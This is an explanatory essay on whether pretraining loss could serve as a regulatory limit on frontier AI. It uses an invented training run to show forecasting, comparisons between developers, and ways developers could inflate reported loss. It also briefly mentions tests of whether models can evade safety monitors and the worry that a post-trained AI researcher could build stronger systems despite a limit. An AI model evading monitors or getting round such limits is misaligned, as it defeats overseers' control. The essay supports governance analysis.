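The regulator can look up how well the two previous models performed after post-training, since both are on the market. Suppose they scored 140 and 152 on a capability index. A straight line through their losses and scores rises 2.4 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss, and predicts a score between 159 and 169 for the new model. But using this line assumes that the whole 12-point gain came from lower loss, when some of it came from better post-training.

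If half of the 12 points came from post-training, roughly the share in Ivanov's regression on open models, lower loss would add between 3.6 and 8.4 points this time. Further improvements in post-training could add anywhere from nothing to 22 points, the difference between o3 and GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. The forecast would then run from 156 to 182, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the previous two models. In this case, the regulator most needs the plan for post-training.

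Forecasts of hazardous capabilities are the most uncertain, and no experiment has measured the error in forecasting them from loss. The closest forecasts predicted agents' scores on cyber tasks from release dates rather than loss, and they appear to have been too low. The regulator could reasonably expect the new model to be at least as good at hacking as the last one if the held-out text is code and the post-training is no worse. It can infer much less about biology, because a developer can filter hazardous biology out of the training data while leaving general scores almost unchanged. Knowing whether the developer did so would change the forecast more than any other missing fact.

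The regulator can still use the report to decide when to act. If the first 60 per cent of the run took 90 days, the rest should take about 60 days at the same speed, so the regulator knows roughly how long it has to prepare tests. It also has good reason to ask for more information, because the new model will probably have a lower loss than either of its predecessors. But the report would not be a sound basis for declaring the model safe or for banning it.

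### What a fuller report would add

The developer could add five things to the report, some much more useful than others: the learning-rate schedule, the mixture of training data, the held-out text, the post-training plan and interim test scores.

With the schedule and the loss curve of a finished smaller run, the regulator could estimate the final drop in loss instead of guessing it. In small-scale experiments, the best formulas had average errors below 0.2 per cent and worst errors below 1 per cent. The invented run is much larger, so if the regulator allows an error of 1 per cent either way, the final loss should be between 0.757 and 0.773. That range is less than half as wide as before. The forecast of the finished model's score barely narrows, to between 159 and 183, because almost all of its uncertainty comes from post-training.

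The data mixture shows whether the regulator can compare the new model with its predecessors. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data perform similarly when their losses are similar, so the previous models are a much better guide if the mixture hasn't changed. The mixture also shows any special data that the developer plans to add near the end of training, and which subjects it has filtered. The regulator would need to know each source's share of the tokens in each phase and the filtering rules, not just the list of sources.

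With the held-out text, the regulator can measure loss by subject instead of relying on one average. Suppose the forecast improvement from 0.83 to 0.765 applies to code, but a checkpoint's loss on virology articles is no better than the previous model's. The regulator would then have little reason to expect a large gain in virology from pretraining alone, but would still have to check whether later training or tools could supply the missing knowledge. If the developer also provides the loss on every token, forecasting methods such as NeuNeu can use details lost in the average.

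The post-training plan helps most with the finished model's score. Suppose the developer intends to use the same reinforcement learning method and tasks as last time with twice the compute. The previous model's pass rate on held-out problems rose from 20 to 52 per cent, on a curve that approaches 60 per cent:

pass rate = 20 + 40 × C / (C + C_mid)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its total gain. The previous model used four times C_mid. Eight times C_mid would give a pass rate of 55.6 per cent, an improvement of only 3.6 points. This calculation assumes that the better base model doesn't raise the ceiling, which it may well do. Even so, a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3 looks less likely when the method isn't changing. If the regulator judged that post-training would add 4 to 8 index points instead of 0 to 22,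 its forecast would narrow to between 163 and 169. The developer could still change the plan afterwards, so the regulator would also need prompt notice of changes.

Interim test scores are the most direct evidence, because they let the regulator observe some abilities instead of inferring them. They also accounted for most of NeuNeu's advantage over the usual forecasting method. One clear success on a hazard test, such as a checkpoint completing a simulated attack on a company network, can be enough to show without a scaling law that the developer already has a model with that ability. A score of zero is harder to interpret. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 independent attempts in a row, and some abilities appear only late in training or after post-training.

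A mid-run test can also underestimate what the developer already has. In the invented run, the loss is 0.820 at the 60 per cent mark, only slightly better than the previous model's final 0.83. But the developer could copy that checkpoint and train the copy for another 10 per cent of the planned run while lowering the learning rate to zero. With the same constants, the copy would reach about 0.785. More than two-thirds of the expected improvement over the previous model is therefore already available, although the curve shows less than a sixth of it. Anyone who stole the checkpoint could do the same. A regulator would learn more from testing a copy after this extra training and some post-training than from testing the raw checkpoint.

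### Comparing losses from different developers

Loss is harder to compare between developers than between one developer's successive models, because each developer measures it on its own text and in its own tokens. Mowshowitz thinks this matters little at first, since the most important information is how loss changes within one family of models. But a single limit on loss for all developers would require them to report it in the same unit.

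Tokens are the easiest difference to correct, by measuring the loss per byte:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

Computers store text in units called bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. In this invented example, two developers measure their models on the same file.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Bytes per token | 3.6 | 4.2 |
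| Loss per byte | 0.211 | 0.200 |

Developer B's model predicts the file better, and A's model has the lower loss per token only because its tokens are shorter. Researchers often convert loss per byte to bits by dividing it by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which gives 0.305 bits per byte for A and 0.289 for B.

Both developers also have to give their models the same amount of preceding text. A model given 100 pages of a program before predicting the next line can look up variable names, whereas one given only half a page has to guess them. A measurement rule would therefore have to specify the length of the passages and whether the first tokens of each count.

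Dividing by bytes doesn't help if the texts differ, since one company's code may be more repetitive than another's. Comparing the slopes of two companies' curves can also mislead. Suppose both companies have a loss of 0.76, but the unavoidable part is 0.30 on one company's text and 0.60 on the other's. If each removes a tenth of its avoidable loss, the first company's loss falls by 0.046 and the second's by 0.016, so the first curve would look almost three times as steep for the same proportional progress.

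Differences in training emphasis remain a problem even when every model is tested on the same text, because a model trained mostly on code will look strong on code. A company's models also have an advantage on its internal code if they have trained on other parts of the same codebase, with the same naming habits and software libraries.

Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies is difficult. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, is more optimistic. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a reasonable third party could fairly easily create one dataset for all frontier companies.

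Ivanov's experiment with open models shows how such a dataset might work. Its three mixtures of text, all newer than the models' training data, gave similar results. This suggests that the choice of text may matter less than the objections imply, at least for general capability. The choice would matter more for a single subject such as virology.

The experiment also illustrates why someone has to keep a fixed copy of the text. Ivanov published the code but not the text, for copyright reasons, and warns that collecting it again may not produce identical data. A third party could keep one copy and use a secure machine to test each developer's base model on it, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The third party would have to keep the text private, because a developer that obtained it could train on it. New models would eventually train on text from the same period, so the third party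 would also need to replace the dataset from time to time and test some old models on both versions to make the results comparable.

Another drawback of recent text is that language models write a growing share of it, and a model may predict text from its own predecessors unusually well. The third party could reduce this advantage by commissioning new writing and code from people, at greater cost.

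### Manipulating the numbers

A developer has little reason to exaggerate its loss today, but it would have a strong one if a high loss allowed it to keep training. Ivanov gives the simplest example of how to do this, which Larsen and colleagues also use. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one.

A less obvious version could hide a generation of progress. Suppose the true loss is 0.765 and one token in 200 contains a Z. The developer makes the model give each of those tokens a probability of one in a million, which raises the loss on each from the usual 0.8 to 13.8. The average loss rises by 13.0/200, or 0.065, to 0.830, so the new model appears to predict no better than its predecessor.

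An auditor who saw the loss on each token would notice this immediately, because nearly all the extra loss falls on tokens containing a Z. The auditor could also try to undo the trick by adding a constant to those tokens' scores before the model converts the scores into probabilities. If that small correction reduced the loss from 0.830 to 0.765, the original figure would clearly be misleading. A genuine improvement of that size would take about 100 times as much compute at the rate Magic measured.

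Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and datasets to look for such tricks. They also suggest elicitation, a short period of extra training to bring out abilities that the developer may have hidden. A large drop in loss after very little training would be suspicious but not proof, because any model improves somewhat when it trains on text similar to the test. The auditor would have to compare the drop with that of an honestly trained model given the same extra training.

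Some changes could raise the loss without being clear cases of cheating. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, splitting text into tokens in an odd way, and using data that worsens the loss in a way that extra training can't easily reverse. Each could have a legitimate purpose. An auditor who knew exactly what the developer did might still have no rule for deciding whether it was manipulation.

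A developer could also report a higher loss by changing which checkpoint it calls the base model. In the invented run, the loss would be about 0.802 just before the learning rate starts to fall. If the developer declared pretraining finished at that point and called the last fifth of the run "mid-training", it could report 0.802 instead of 0.765 without altering any measurement. A rule would need to say which checkpoint counts, and might require developers to report the lowest loss that any version of the model reaches before reinforcement learning.

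Developers can also understate compute by leaving out what they used to generate training data with another model, or by counting only the final run when it began from an earlier model's parameters. Records of chip use help an auditor check the reported figures, but the auditor still needs to know which jobs contributed to which model. In Faisal's account, Kaplan wants third-party auditors embedded in AI companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders can't access. These auditors could also check loss and compute.

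### Proposals for using loss

Pachocki would base shared limits on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki lists four difficulties: comparing companies, the lack of a link between loss and specific tests that people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how much of the loss is unavoidable. The last makes it hard to choose a limit, because nobody knows how much capability a further 0.05 reduction in loss would add.

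Supporters see loss as an improvement on compute alone. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally under the name Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute. Tenobrus says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater compute efficiency, which a limit on compute would miss. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit under many possible arrangements.

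Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and is willing to work on shared measures, but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss is easy to manipulate, and a limit on it would miss much of what makes models capable, as o3 and GPT-4.5 illustrate. The limit could also push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Faisal reports might be less safe. Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score for the finished model (such as the ECI), tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

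Kaplan's measures would fill the largest gap in the invented report, because they cover the model after post-training. However, a developer can't calculate them until the model is finished, whereas it can report loss every day of a pretraining run. Regulators could get some warning by using loss to decide when to examine a model, and then use Kaplan's measures to decide what to do.

The AI Futures Project supports limits on loss as part of a larger arrangement. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least a few months. They conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI progress. They think existing base models may already be strong enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. If they are right, a limit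 on loss would not be enough, even with perfect measurement and honest reporting.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that accumulates unused while the limit is in force. Suppose a limit held OpenAI's loss at 0.76 for a year while its researchers kept improving their methods at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026. By the end of the year, the company might know how to reach about 0.60, if the trend could continue that far. It could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or it broke the agreement, and so could a rival that stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

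Larsen and colleagues still favour the simple version. A delay gives people more time to prepare, so an overhang makes matters worse only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Companies might also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice flagrant manipulation and could then amend the standard. They also want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't include.

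The main disagreement is about what happens when a limit covers only part of a model's development. Kaplan emphasises that companies would shift effort to the uncovered part. Larsen and colleagues think a partial limit would establish a standard that companies could later extend. Ivanov estimates that a limit could at most halve progress. That estimate is compatible with either view because it assumes that post-training continues at its past rate. If companies responded by investing more in post-training, the slowdown would be smaller.

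### Compute thresholds in current law

Governments have so far based their rules on compute instead of loss. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

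The hypothetical run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 5 per cent of its planned compute. Its developer would know this before starting, so the Commission should learn of the model before there is a useful loss curve. A notification based on loss could not be made that early without a forecast.

A regulator that can examine a model itself doesn't have to judge it by its loss and compute. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

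A technical standard could specify how to measure loss, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a code of practice instead. The European Parliament notes that the code, unlike an official standard, doesn't give developers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the law also covers models for which the developer intends to use that much compute. The invented model would therefore qualify from the start, although it passes the threshold only halfway through pretraining. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the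 Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU Act and the laws in California and New York do not require developers to report pretraining loss.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. But it is an imperfect guide to risk, so Heim and Koessler don't think it should determine by itself which safety measures a model needs. They think regulators should use it to identify models that warrant notification and testing, then use the test results to guide the choice of safety measures. They also expect regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

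Sara Hooker is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that compute thresholds as governments have implemented them are short-sighted and likely to fail. Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

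Improvements in compute efficiency support Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds. At the yearly rates of improvement researchers have estimated, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 could match one trained with between 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. Most Claude models released in 2026 already fall below 10²⁶ FLOP. This is compatible with Heim and Koessler's argument, since they never claimed that a filter would work without updates, but California's and New York's thresholds could soon miss models that deserve testing. Lowering them would catch more of these models, but also more that pose little risk.

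California may move towards testing models directly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations, not yet law, that would require independent safety testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Testing during training could give the state results while the developer still has time to change the run.
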